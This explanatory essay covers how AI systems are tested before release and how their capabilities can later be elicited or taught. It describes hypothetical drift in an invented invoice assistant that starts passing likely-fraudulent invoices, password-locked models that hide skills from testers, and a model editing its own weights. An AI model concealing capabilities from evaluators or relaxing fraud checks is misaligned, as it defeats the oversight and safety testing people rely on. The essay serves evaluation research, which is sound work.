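# Testing what an AI system could be modified to do

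## How AI systems are tested, and how they can change afterwards

Companies and government institutes test AI systems before release, mainly to learn what the systems can do and whether any of those abilities are dangerous. Each test covers one version of a system and lasts a few days or weeks. Afterwards, people write new instructions for the system, connect it to tools, retrain it, or download it and alter it, and some systems also adapt to their own experience. Evaluators therefore try to estimate what a system could do after such changes, as well as what it can do now.

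In an invented example, a software firm sells an assistant called Clerk, which handles invoices for small businesses. On release day, testers give Clerk 300 invoices on which the supplier's bank account differs from the one on file, a common sign of fraud. In 294 cases, Clerk stops and asks a person. A month later, at one customer, it lets about half of such invoices through, although the firm has released no new version. Clerk keeps notes on each customer and reads them before every task. One of this customer's suppliers had changed banks, and staff told Clerk several times that the mismatch was harmless. Clerk recorded this as "mismatches here are usually fine", without naming the supplier. The customer's IT manager has also connected Clerk to the bank, so it can now send payments that it could previously only draft.

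### Model, system and weights

Clerk is built around a model, a program that turns inputs into outputs. Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm runs the model on billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. The result is a very large file of numbers.

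Customers use a system, which combines one or more models with other components. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to a chat interface, content processing and web access. Two of the other components, the prompt and the scaffold, come up constantly in testing. The prompt is the text that the model receives, including the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Clerk's notes and bank connection are part of the scaffold, and neither changes the model's weights.

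Changing a model's weights usually requires further training. Fine-tuning means training a finished model on a smaller set of examples or tasks, such as a collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores what the model does, and an algorithm shifts the weights towards behaviour that scores well.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) shows how a reward can train a model to follow a threshold that no one has written into it. Cursor makes a code editor, and its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit. Suppose the company wants a suggestion to appear only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can assign a reward of 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one and 0 to showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25. This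 is greater than zero only when *p* is above 25%, so training pushes the model's weights towards showing suggestions only above that threshold. Cursor's real reward is more complicated. The model trained with it made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

### Train, freeze, evaluate, release

A capability evaluation is a structured test of which tasks a system can perform, and how well. Evaluators choose the tasks, the prompt, the scaffold and the number of attempts, then run the system and score the results. For dangerous subjects, they may also bring in experts who probe the system with increasingly sophisticated requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as what something can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The qualification matters because a score applies only to the model with the prompt,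 tools and number of attempts used in the test.

A developer usually trains a model, freezes its weights, lets evaluators test it, and then releases it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that the freeze is easy to overlook. In its simplified account, a government institute tests model *M* and writes a report, and then the developer releases *M* or holds it back. The report is useful to the public only because people use the same *M* that the institute tested. Tests of this kind are snapshot evaluations, in which evaluators examine one fixed version and take the result as evidence about later use.

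Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), divide the assumption into two parts. Evaluators assume that the system will respond the same way over time, and that it will respond the same way to every user. Neither held for Clerk, which changed within a month and at only one customer. Retesting Clerk's weights without that customer's notes would give the same reassuring result as on release day.

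The assumption that a system stays the same after testing still mostly holds for its weights. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes most current AI systems as static after deployment, and Jain contrasted Cursor's practice with that of other providers, most of which release a new named model every few months. Evaluators can test each of these releases as a fixed model. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that evaluators also test fine-tuned versions and versions that have not yet had safety training, which gives some idea of what a deliberate change to the weights would bring out. They identify a gap in testing for changes that build up through ordinary use.

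Commercial pressure is pushing towards AI systems that keep learning after release. A model trained in January has no information about a software library released in March, and it will repeat a mistake however often users correct it. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) uses "train-then-fix" to mean stopping all learning at release and retraining once performance has degraded. The paper argues that this only postpones the problem, and that many deployed systems already receive the feedback they would need to keep learning. For instance, coding assistants record which suggestions their users accept.

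### Who can change a system after the test

Several parties can alter a system once the evaluators have finished, and their reach differs a good deal.

| Who makes the change | What they can change | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, standing instructions, filters, tools and the rest of the scaffold | Until the developer's next update, usually for all users |
| Ordinary user | The prompt and the conversation; stored memory and connected tools, where the product allows it; on some services, the weights of a separate copy, through fine-tuning | A conversation's effect ends with the session; memory and connections last until someone removes them; a fine-tuned copy lasts as long as the provider keeps it |
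| Holder of downloaded weights | Everything, including the weights and any safeguards trained into them | Indefinitely, in that copy and in any copies made from it |
| The system itself | Notes, files and stored instructions; in research systems, its own code or weights | Until someone deletes the stored material or restores an earlier version |

The developer keeps some control in three of these rows, because the system runs on the developer's computers or reports back to the developer. The exception is the open-weight model, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as one whose parameters anyone on the internet can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers cannot recall such a model, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run it where nobody is monitoring. A test of the original model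 therefore doesn't cover the modified versions that people make from it.

Editing a tiny fraction of a model's weights can substantially change its performance. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment at MIT in which GPT-6 Astra, a large OpenAI model, edited 0.016% of a small model's weights. The small model's score on a 500-problem mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

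The same article mainly covers a case that belongs in the table's last row. Researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other universities gave an open 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights, graded answers to practice problems, and a programming workspace with the training tools switched off. The model could try out an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. In eight reported sessions under the second of two protocols, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

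The result is modest so far. The paper had not been peer reviewed, The Rio Times found no independent replication, and three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Each session also started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Still, weights can no longer be omitted entirely from the fourth row.

### Four levels of adaptation

Some of the changes in the table are deliberate, such as a new release or a user's fine-tuning run. Pacchiardi and colleagues focus instead on continual learning, meaning adaptation to experience after release. They describe a system by its internal state, *z*, which may include the conversation so far, stored memories and the weights. The system draws its response to an input *x* from a probability distribution, *p*(· | *z*, *x*), so the same input can get a different response if *z* changes. Their levels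 differ in which part of *z* can change.

In a frozen system, nothing in *z* changes, so each response depends only on the current input. For example, a shop uses a frozen system when it sends product reviews to a language model for sorting, each in a new request with no history. Many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) also work this way, and the system answers each question with no trace of the previous one.

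In-context adaptation happens within a single session. In an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, for example, the model receives the earlier turns along with the new question, and they affect its answer. The effect disappears when the session ends, but it can do harm before then. Current models can become less accurate as a conversation grows long, and users can, over a series of turns, get a model to comply with requests it would have refused at first.

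Storage-based adaptation lasts beyond the session because the system writes information to an external store and retrieves it later. ChatGPT's memory across conversations works this way, and so do Clerk's notes. The model's weights don't change, so the same model can be part of a frozen, in-context or storage-based system, depending on what the developer has built around it.

Parameter-based adaptation changes a system's parameters, most often its weights, in response to what happens in use. The nearest commercial example is Composer, Cursor's model for larger coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a loop that starts with billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from live use. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, and runs the new version through its test suites to check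 for significant regressions. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new version. A full cycle takes about five hours.

Composer is a borderline case. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new releases from providers, and Cursor does test and release each version, but it does so several times a day, with updates based directly on ordinary use. Less supervised forms are still at the research stage. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a method that Google researchers presented in October 2026, in which a model periodically stops taking input and transfers what it has learned in use to its long-term weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged in January 2026 that continual learning was not yet in use at scale in the most advanced models.

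Researchers disagree about whether the middle two levels count as learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves "continual learning" for changes to the weights and treats memory as looking something up. It draws this distinction because someone who finds a harmful document in a system's store can delete it, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues count both as learning, because both make behaviour depend on past experience. The broader usage seems better for testers, because Clerk's release-day result stopped being true at one customer even though its weights never changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that evaluators should track how a system changes as it learns.

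### Capability and propensity

The two changes to Clerk are different in kind. The bank connection gave it a new power, to send money. The line in its notes gave it no power at all and only made it less likely to stop and ask. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, put the distinction informally: a capability is what a system can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do. (Pacchiardi and colleagues would draw a further line and class the bank connection as an "affordance", their word for tools and permissions, since Clerk itself became no more skilled.)

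Either a system's capabilities or its propensities can determine whether it succeeds at a task. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with excellent communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, which makes it less likely to succeed at persuasion. The two also require different mathematics. In standard test theory, the chance of success rises steadily with ability. But a system can have too much of a propensity as well as too little. A financial adviser with no aversion to risk is reckless, and one with an extreme aversion never invests. The paper therefore gives each task a lower and an upper bound, *b*ₗ and *b*ᵤ, and predicts success when the system's level of the propensity, *θ*, falls between them.

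Romero and colleagues have extended the method to 28 propensities, including risk aversion, need for power and the habit of answering without the necessary information. They also note that the European Union's code of practice for AI suggests taking propensities into account. The measurements are still rough. On a scale from −3 to +3, an AI rater that was given only a task and its scoring guide reproduced the intended bounds exactly for 30.5% of 8,374 tasks, and came within one step at both ends for 83.2%.

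Composer is a real example of a model whose propensity shifted during training. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalized for code it didn't write, so it moved towards asking clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Jackson and colleagues noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward, because they expected the rate of editing to fall steeply otherwise. Nothing in their account suggests that Composer had become worse at editing code, and a test that told it to make a particular edit might well have shown that its skill was unchanged.

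The same caution applies to good behaviour in a test. When Clerk stopped on 294 of 300 suspicious invoices, the testers measured its propensity to stop under one prompt and with no notes. They learned very little about how well Clerk could prepare a fraudulent payment for someone who had rewritten its instructions or retrained its model to comply.

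## What it means to say that a system could do something

To say that Clerk "could" prepare a fraudulent payment may be to make any of four claims:

- Clerk does it when a customer asks.
- Clerk would do it if it tried, although at present it refuses or does something else.
- Clerk would do it after a small change, such as a new prompt or an afternoon of fine-tuning.
- Someone could train Clerk to do it, given enough examples, money and time.

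A release-day test directly measures only what Clerk does when asked. At the other extreme, a developer learns very little from the claim that someone could train Clerk to do a task, because that is true of almost any large model and almost any task. Decisions about release depend mostly on the two claims in between, which are the hardest to make precise.

Philosophers have long distinguished having a skill from being able to acquire it. In *De Anima*, Aristotle notes that we may call someone a knower either because human beings can learn or because that person has learned grammar. The grammarian can use this knowledge at will unless something external prevents it, whereas the other person must first be taught. According to *Potentiality in Aristotle's Psychology and Ethics*, Aristotle's early work distinguished only between having knowledge and using it, and *De Anima* added the potential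 to acquire it. An untrained neural network is a potential translator in roughly the way a newborn is, while a trained translation model that is not in use is like a grammarian who is silent. A model that would translate well after seeing ten examples is harder to classify.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists similarly distinguish competence from performance, following the linguist Noam Chomsky. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a well-prepared student who panics performs badly despite having it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a single success or failure does not establish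 whether an AI system has a capacity.

Language models can fail for reasons that have little to do with the skill under test. Millière and Rathkopf discuss an experiment on whether models track grammar. Researchers asked models which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences without asking a question. The probabilities often gave better results, because a model can assign higher probability to grammatical sentences without being good at answering questions about them. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes treating these probabilities as the model's competence and its prompted answers as its performance.

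A model may also lack enough computation to complete a task. Millière and Rathkopf describe a model that refines its internal state over repeated passes before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who needed larger jars for home-made lamps because something was too big. With the same weights, the model favoured "jars" after a few passes and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more.

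### The conditional account

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin (2024) give an account of capability that allows for such failures. On their account, a model consists of its architecture and weights, while the prompt, sampling settings and tools are background conditions that a tester can vary without changing the model. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) adopts the same division. The tester also has to specify what counts as doing the task, by choosing a range of cases and a standard of success.

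A system that can do a task must succeed at it reliably. A program that picks words at random will very rarely produce a flawless contract, but this does not mean it can draft contracts. How much reliability is enough depends on the task. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines this more precisely, sorting tasks by the probability that a model solves them within a computational budget. If the probability is above a threshold *δ*, the model solves the task reliably. If it is below a tiny value *ε*, success is practically impossible. Many tasks lie between the two.

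A model can fail reliably because of a poor prompt, so Harding and Sharadin require only that it succeed under *some* set of background conditions. But the right prompt can also make a model succeed by accident. For example, if Clerk is instructed to answer "570" to everything, it will give the correct total for an invoice with items of £230 and £340 without adding anything. A model that has memorized the test answers succeeds in much the same way. Harding and Sharadin therefore count a success only if the model is trying to do the task.

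A model is "trying" to add, in the sense used here, if adding is the best explanation of its output. The model doesn't need to have intentions. Testers can check whether it is trying to add by changing the input. The answer should change if £230 becomes £240, but not if "What is the total?" becomes "What does this come to?" A model can pass this check even if it gets its sums wrong.

The finished account is that a model can do a task if, under at least one set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. With *k* for the conditions and *r* for the required reliability, one can write this as

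*P*(success | attempt, *k*) ≥ *r*, for at least one *k*.

Suppose a tester asks Clerk for 100 fraudulent payment instructions. Clerk refuses 80 times and makes 20 attempts, of which 18 would work. Its plain score is 18%, but its success rate when it tries is 90%. The plain score depends on both Clerk's skill and its tendency to refuse. The 90% could overstate Clerk's skill if Clerk attempted only the easiest 20 cases. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of cases.

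*Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) reports a test in which researchers explicitly asked three models for solutions that did not rely on ordinary cause and effect. The models supplied them in 80–87% of trials. The paper treats this as evidence of a capability that the models' usual answers don't show. But there were only 30 trials per model, and the researchers added them after the main study without registering a plan in advance.

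### A computation inside the model

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a rival view, on which a capability is a computation inside the model. On this view, a model can add if it contains a circuit (a connected part of the network) that performs addition, even if that circuit is never active. The view appeals to people worried about later changes, since fine-tuning might activate an unused circuit. Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, so their account doesn't directly address what the original model could become.

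Some evidence suggests that models hold more information than their answers reveal. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) compared models' performance on language tasks with what researchers could read from their internal activity, and found that the internal measure was higher. Fine-tuning the models to follow instructions narrowed the gap without significantly changing the internal measure.

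A network may contain information that a researcher can read but that plays no part in its answers. If connecting an addition circuit to the output would take months of retraining, it would be odd to say that the model can already add. The kind of computation also matters. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a giant table of memorized sums would not amount to competence at addition, because it would be useless for new sums, but that a general method would count even if no human adds that way. A network can already have a general method while memorized answers still lower its score on new problems. Researchers found this in networks trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock.

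### A locked model, a refuser and a novice

None of the three models below shows the skill in an ordinary test.

| Model | Conditional account | Computation inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Performs well only when the prompt contains a password | Has the capability, because it succeeds with the password | Has it, if the computation is still there without the password |
| Has had training to refuse | Has it, if it succeeds whenever it complies | Has it, if the training left the computation in place |
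| Has never learned the task | Lacks it, unless a prompt may teach the task | Lacks it, although some of the parts may be present |

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it did not. They say that a model *exhibits* a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs, and *possesses* it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the capability itself. For translating single French words, an instruction to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt containing a French–English dictionary is not. A password contains no knowledge of programming, so a model that programs well only after receiving one already possessed the capability.

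The conditional account leads to the same conclusion, but a tester without the password could easily reach the wrong one. The locked model's poor answers look like honest attempts because they change when the problem changes and stay the same when only the wording does. The tester would have no reason to discard them, and would conclude that the model lacks the skill. The account requires success under some conditions, but the tester has no complete list of possible conditions.

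Refusals are easier to spot, and a tester can exclude them as non-attempts. A harder case is a model trained so thoroughly that no prompt gets it to try. "If it tried, it would succeed" may still be true of such a model, yet Harding and Sharadin concede that we would want to say the training had removed the ability. Philosophers of human action face a similar problem. In *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, Vetter and Jaster (2017) examine the idea that an ability is a disposition to succeed when one tries, and find that it shares some problems with older "if you tried, you would" theories.

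The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives fragility and solubility as examples of dispositions, which are properties an object can have without ever showing them. A fragile glass, for instance, may never break. Philosophers say that a disposition is *masked* when something stops it from showing without removing it, as packing material does for the glass. A content filter masks a model's capability in this way when it blocks harmful answers. The model keeps the capability, but the system of model and filter cannot deliver the result.

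A disposition is *finkish* if the event that should trigger it makes it disappear. The philosopher David Lewis imagined a sorcerer who would change a glass's structure the moment anything struck it. A provider could do something similar by switching to a weaker model whenever a request mentions malware, so customers would never see what the stronger model can do with those requests. Here the switch is outside the model, but training might also build one into the weights. Handfield argues in *Unfinkable dispositions* that nothing inside an object can make its dispositions finkish, though other philosophers disagree. If he is right, a model that always switches itself to weaker behaviour lacks the disposition to give the stronger answer. For safety, it matters more who can remove the switch. A perfect refuser is as harmless as a model that never learned the task if the user can only send prompts,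 but someone who holds the weights may be able to undo the refusal.

The novice is a problem for the conditional account because models can learn from a prompt. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* gives the example of Gemini 1.5, a Google model that learned to translate English into Kalamang, a language new to it, from teaching material in its prompt. If the prompt counts only as a background condition, the account implies that Gemini could translate into Kalamang before anyone gave it the material. Checking whether it was trying doesn't help, since it really is translating once it has the material. Greenblatt and colleagues' "reasonable prompt" rule excludes the teaching material, but doesn't clearly allow or exclude a prompt with a dozen sample sentences. The computation view avoids this result only if researchers can tell a circuit for Kalamang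 from a general circuit for learning languages. Researchers need further measurements to tell whether a prompt or fine-tuning run revealed an ability or taught it.

### The objection that any system could do anything

If changes to the weights are allowed, the answer to whether a system could do something is nearly always yes. Similarly, a general-purpose computer can in principle run any program, so a laptop used to store recipes could play chess at grandmaster level, but we learn nothing about the laptop from that.

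Neural networks are similarly flexible. Most language models are transformers, a type of network that can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired if it is large enough and has the right weights. Allowing only changes to the prompt does not fully solve the problem. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* describes a 2024 result by Petrov and colleagues, in which prompts alone enable a relatively small transformer with fixed weights to approximate any such function.

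These theorems prove that suitable weights or prompts exist, but not that anyone could find them at a reasonable cost. The construction by Petrov and colleagues requires hand-set weights and unrealistically long prompts, and ordinary training may never produce a model like it. The objection therefore applies to the claim that a system "could be trained to do it" when no budget is specified, but not to the claim that it "could be trained to do it for 10,000 dollars", which is false of many systems.

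### Fixing a budget

Let *S* be the released system and *C*(*S*) its score on a fixed set of tasks. Let *m* be a modification, and *m*(*S*) the system after that modification. The highest capability within reach of a budget *B* is

*C\**(*B*) = max { *C*(*m*(*S*)) : cost(*m*) ≤ *B* }.

*C\**(*B*) is the highest score that any modification within budget *B* produces. The elicitation gap, *C\**(*B*) − *C*(*S*), is the difference between that score and the system's current score. Leaving the system unmodified is within any budget, so the gap is never negative. A larger budget allows every modification that a smaller one does, so *C\**(*B*) never falls as *B* grows.

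An estimate of the resources needed for a modification has to include those needed to find it. Typing a password takes a second, but someone who doesn't know it must search for it or do enough fine-tuning to make it unnecessary. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra's edit to a small model's weights was tiny, but finding it took a model much more capable than the one being edited. The estimate also needs to cover data, computing time, skill and money. Access should be stated separately, because a user who can only send prompts can't fine-tune the system, however much money they have.

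Harding and Sharadin suggest a similar idea, that the computing power needed to fine-tune a model to show a capability might measure how hard the capability is to elicit. A budget also makes the Kalamang case easier to handle. If anyone can download a textbook and paste it into a prompt, getting the model to translate Kalamang takes little effort, whether or not it "had" the capability beforehand.

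Suppose Clerk, as released, succeeds on 20% of a set of difficult fraud tasks, and testers know the best result at three further budgets.

| Budget | Modification | Success rate | Elicitation gap | Cost of each added point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | None | 20% | 0 points | – |
| $100 | Prompt work | 35% | 15 points | About $7 |
| $10,000 | Fine-tuning | 60% | 40 points | About $400 |
| $10 million | Retraining | 95% | 75 points | About $285,000 |

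The last column shows the extra spending per extra point gained at each step. Only the rise from 20% to 35% is much evidence of a latent capability. If the prompt doesn't contain the answers or a fraud manual, a hundred dollars of prompt work can't add much skill to a model, so Clerk probably already had most of the skill that produced those 15 points. The fine-tuning result is ambiguous, since 10,000 dollars could pay for a few examples that draw out an existing skill or for thousands that teach a new one. The retraining result is almost no evidence of what capabilities Clerk had on release day, because the same money might have taken a quite different model to 95%.

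Ledger, a rival to Clerk, succeeds on 30% of the tasks as released, 31% after 100 dollars of work, 33% after 10,000 dollars and 95% after 10 million. Ledger's release score is more worrying for safety than Clerk's, and both systems reach the same score after 10 million dollars of work. But for a small criminal group with 10,000 dollars to spend, Clerk succeeds on nearly twice as many tasks, at 60% against 33%. An evaluator with only the release and retraining scores would not have seen this difference.

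A curve can also show where to test next. If the firm's limit for acceptable risk is 50%, Clerk crosses it between 100 and 10,000 dollars. Since *C\**(*B*) cannot fall as *B* rises, its value at 2,000 dollars must lie between 35% and 60%, and the firm would learn more from an attempt at that price than from repeating the release-day test. Testers know only the best modification they have found, so each measured point is a lower bound on the true curve. The curve also needs a date, because with better tools and cheaper computing, a result that costs 10,000 dollars this year could cost 1,000 next year.

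## Telling a hidden capability from a newly taught one

Fine-tuning that cost $10,000 raised Clerk's success rate on the difficult fraud tasks from 20% to 60%. Suppose Clerk already had most of that skill, while another model, Scribe, knew nothing about fraud and learned it all from the same examples. If Scribe's success rate also rose from 20% to 60%, we couldn't tell from their accuracy which model had the hidden skill.

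Researchers call the change in Clerk "elicitation" and the change in Scribe "teaching" or "capability creation." The difference matters for safety because someone with little money or expertise may be able to bring out a hidden skill with only a few examples, whereas someone who wants a skill the model lacks has to find the data to teach it. A score can also rise just because the model learns the accepted answer format, if it was already working out the right answers but writing them in a form the marking program rejected.

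Researchers have therefore looked at how much training an improvement takes, on the theory that a model needs less training to show a skill it already has than to learn a new one.

### Training a few dozen parameters

One approach is to limit how much of the model the training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), whose first author is Elizabeth Donoway of the University of California, Berkeley, describes experiments that trained only a randomly chosen subset of a model's parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands or tens of thousands closed 95%. If Clerk followed this pattern, it would reach up to 40% with a hundred trained parameters and 58% with several thousand, compared with 60% with full fine-tuning.

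A hundred numbers of 32 bits each take up 400 bytes, about as much as four or five lines of text. That seems too little space to teach a model arithmetic, so most of the skill was presumably already in the rest of the model.

The share of the gap that training closes follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of trained parameters grows. The paper reports this pattern across task formats, subjects, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The pattern also held when the models could use more computation for each answer.

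"Up to 50%" is the best case, and part of any gap may be due to format. The parameter counts are upper bounds, since someone who chose the parameters well might need fewer. The paper calls the method only "a potential route to distinguish elicitation from teaching". To use it as a test, an evaluator would also need to know what the curve looks like for skills that a model really lacks.

### Counting the bits

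*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) measures how much information a model takes from its training examples. The paper starts from the model's loss, a measure of surprise. If a model gives the right answer a probability of *p*, its loss is −log₂ *p* bits, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit and one eighth gives 3 bits.

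The loss is also the length of a compressed message. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the answers to a set of questions, and both have the same model. The higher the probability the model assigns to an answer, the fewer bits Alice needs to send it. After each answer, Alice and Bob train their copies on it in the same way, so the next message is usually shorter. The total number of bits Alice sends is the sum of the losses on each example, measured just before the model trains on it.

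Some of those bits would be necessary even with the finished model, because its predictions are not perfect. Donoway and colleagues subtract them and call the remainder the excess description length, or EDL:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × *L*.

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i* before the model trains on it, *n* is the number of examples, and *L* is the finished model's average loss on new test examples. If training goes through the data several times, the sum includes only the losses from the first pass.

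Suppose Clerk's losses on five examples are 3.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 bits, and its test loss afterwards is 0.2. The losses add up to 5 bits. At the final test loss, five examples would account for 5 × 0.2 = 1 bit, so the EDL is 4 bits. Scribe also starts at 3.0 and ends at 0.2, but its loss falls in a straight line over 1,000 examples. Its loss averages 1.6 bits, for a total of 1,600 bits. Subtracting 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 leaves about 1,400 bits. Scribe therefore absorbed about 350 times as much information as Clerk, although the two models were equally good at the task both before and after training.

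An evaluator can learn still more by repeating the training with different numbers of examples. In the table, Clerk's loss stays at 0.2 after the fifth example, while Scribe's final test loss depends on where training stops along its straight line.

| Training examples | Clerk: total EDL | Clerk: EDL per example | Scribe: total EDL | Scribe: EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 bits | 0.8 bits | about 0.04 bits | about 0.007 bits |
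| 100 | 4 bits | 0.04 bits | about 14 bits | about 0.14 bits |
| 1,000 | 4 bits | 0.004 bits | about 1,400 bits | about 1.4 bits |

As the data grows, Scribe's EDL per example rises, while Clerk's falls because the later examples contain almost nothing it can still use. According to Donoway and colleagues, a fall is typical of elicitation and a rise is typical of teaching, although the figure for teaching can level off or fall once the model has learned the task.

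One reason for the rise is that many skills have several parts. If a task draws equally on 100 separate facts, it takes about 519 randomly chosen examples, on average, to cover them all. Until then, some test questions will involve facts that weren't in the examples. Elicitation can take far fewer examples because the only thing missing may be which kind of answer the user wants. "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4" or for "a simple addition problem", and a single example may be enough to show which is wanted.

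Another useful property of EDL is that it is zero when the labels have no pattern to learn. If someone assigns one of eight labels to each example at random, a well-calibrated model has a loss of 3 bits on every new example, before and after training, so the EDL is 3*n* − 3*n* = 0. The model may memorize the training labels, but that doesn't help it predict new ones.

The theory assumes that the training and test examples are independent draws from the same source, and that no training step makes the model worse, on average, at new examples. Under these assumptions the expected EDL can't be negative, since each term in the sum compares an earlier model with a final model that is expected to be at least as good. If a developer trains for too long or in steps that are too large, the model can get worse and the EDL can fall below zero. EDL also depends on the training method, so evaluators need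 to use the same method when they compare two models.

Donoway and colleagues summarize some supporting experiments from a companion study of models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In one, researchers taught a model a skill such as multiplication and then measured how much information it needed for a related task. The earlier training reduced that amount by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 and changed the pattern from teaching to elicitation. This is good evidence for the measure because the researchers knew which models already had the skill. *Bits That Count* (2026) similarly reports that a few bits from one example can often unlock a large part of a model's best performance.

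A low EDL doesn't prove that the system already had a skill, because a new rule can be very simple. Teaching Clerk that one supplier's invoice numbers now begin with K, for example, would take only a few bits. A low EDL does show that the change needed little information, which is often what an evaluator most wants to know.

EDL is an average over the test examples, so it can also miss a rare skill. Learning a rule that saves 1 bit on 1% of the test questions adds only about 0.01 bits per example. An evaluator worried about one dangerous task should measure that task separately. Donoway and colleagues also advise scoring only the words that contain the answer, because a model learns the format early and this can look like elicitation.

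### What the original model can reach

The theory of EDL covers supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples with the answers supplied, but not reinforcement learning. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) draws the distinction in a way that applies to both. It defines a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours the model can practically produce with a limited amount of sampling, search and training. Training that makes behaviours in this set more likely is elicitation, and training that enlarges the set is creation.

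The word "practically" is essential, because a language model gives almost any string a probability above zero. Like *C\**(*B*), accessible support depends on a budget.

Li and Liu use a standard result about reinforcement learning to show what training can do within the set. Developers often reward good answers but penalize the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Let *p*₀(*y*) be the original probability of response *y*, *R*(*y*) its reward, and *β* the strength of the penalty. The best trade-off between reward and penalty is a new distribution, *q*, with

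*q*(*y*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*) × exp(*R*(*y*)/*β*).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so one multiplies each original probability by the exponential factor and then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and *β* is 0.1. The factor for a correct answer is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the original model answered correctly with probability 0.001, the new probability is about 22/(22 + 1), or 0.96. A tester who gave each version a single attempt might well conclude that training had created the skill. But if the original probability was 10⁻⁹, the new one is only about 0.00002.

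Under the formula, a weaker penalty (*β* = 0.05) would raise the probability of the one-in-a-billion answer to about 0.33. In practice, however, a model learns from the answers it produces. In a million attempts, it would have only about a 0.1% chance of producing this one, and until it did, there would be nothing to reward.

Li and Liu distinguish four situations, or regimes:

| Regime | The original model | What an improvement requires |
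|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Often produces the behaviour, and the training examples show it clearly | Examples or rewards that make it more consistent |
| Tail reweighting | Produces it rarely, but often enough to find with many attempts | A way to pick out and reinforce the rare successes |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Almost never gets through the unlikely steps that lead to it | Search, tools, or feedback on the steps along the way |
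| Unsupported | Gives it no probability at all | New information, more basic training or a different design |

To illustrate barrier-crossing, suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will complete the whole task about once in 30 billion attempts. If a program checks each step and lets the model retry until it gets that step right, the model needs about 67 single-step attempts to finish. The model is no better at each step, but with the checker it can complete a task that it could almost never complete alone. Developers can then train the model on the successful solutions.

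The training method alone doesn't determine whether a capability was hidden or newly taught. Reinforcement learning may only make a model's rare successes more frequent, and supervised fine-tuning can create a capability if its examples come from a stronger model or a long search. Li and Liu want anyone who claims to have created a capability to say where the new behaviour came from.

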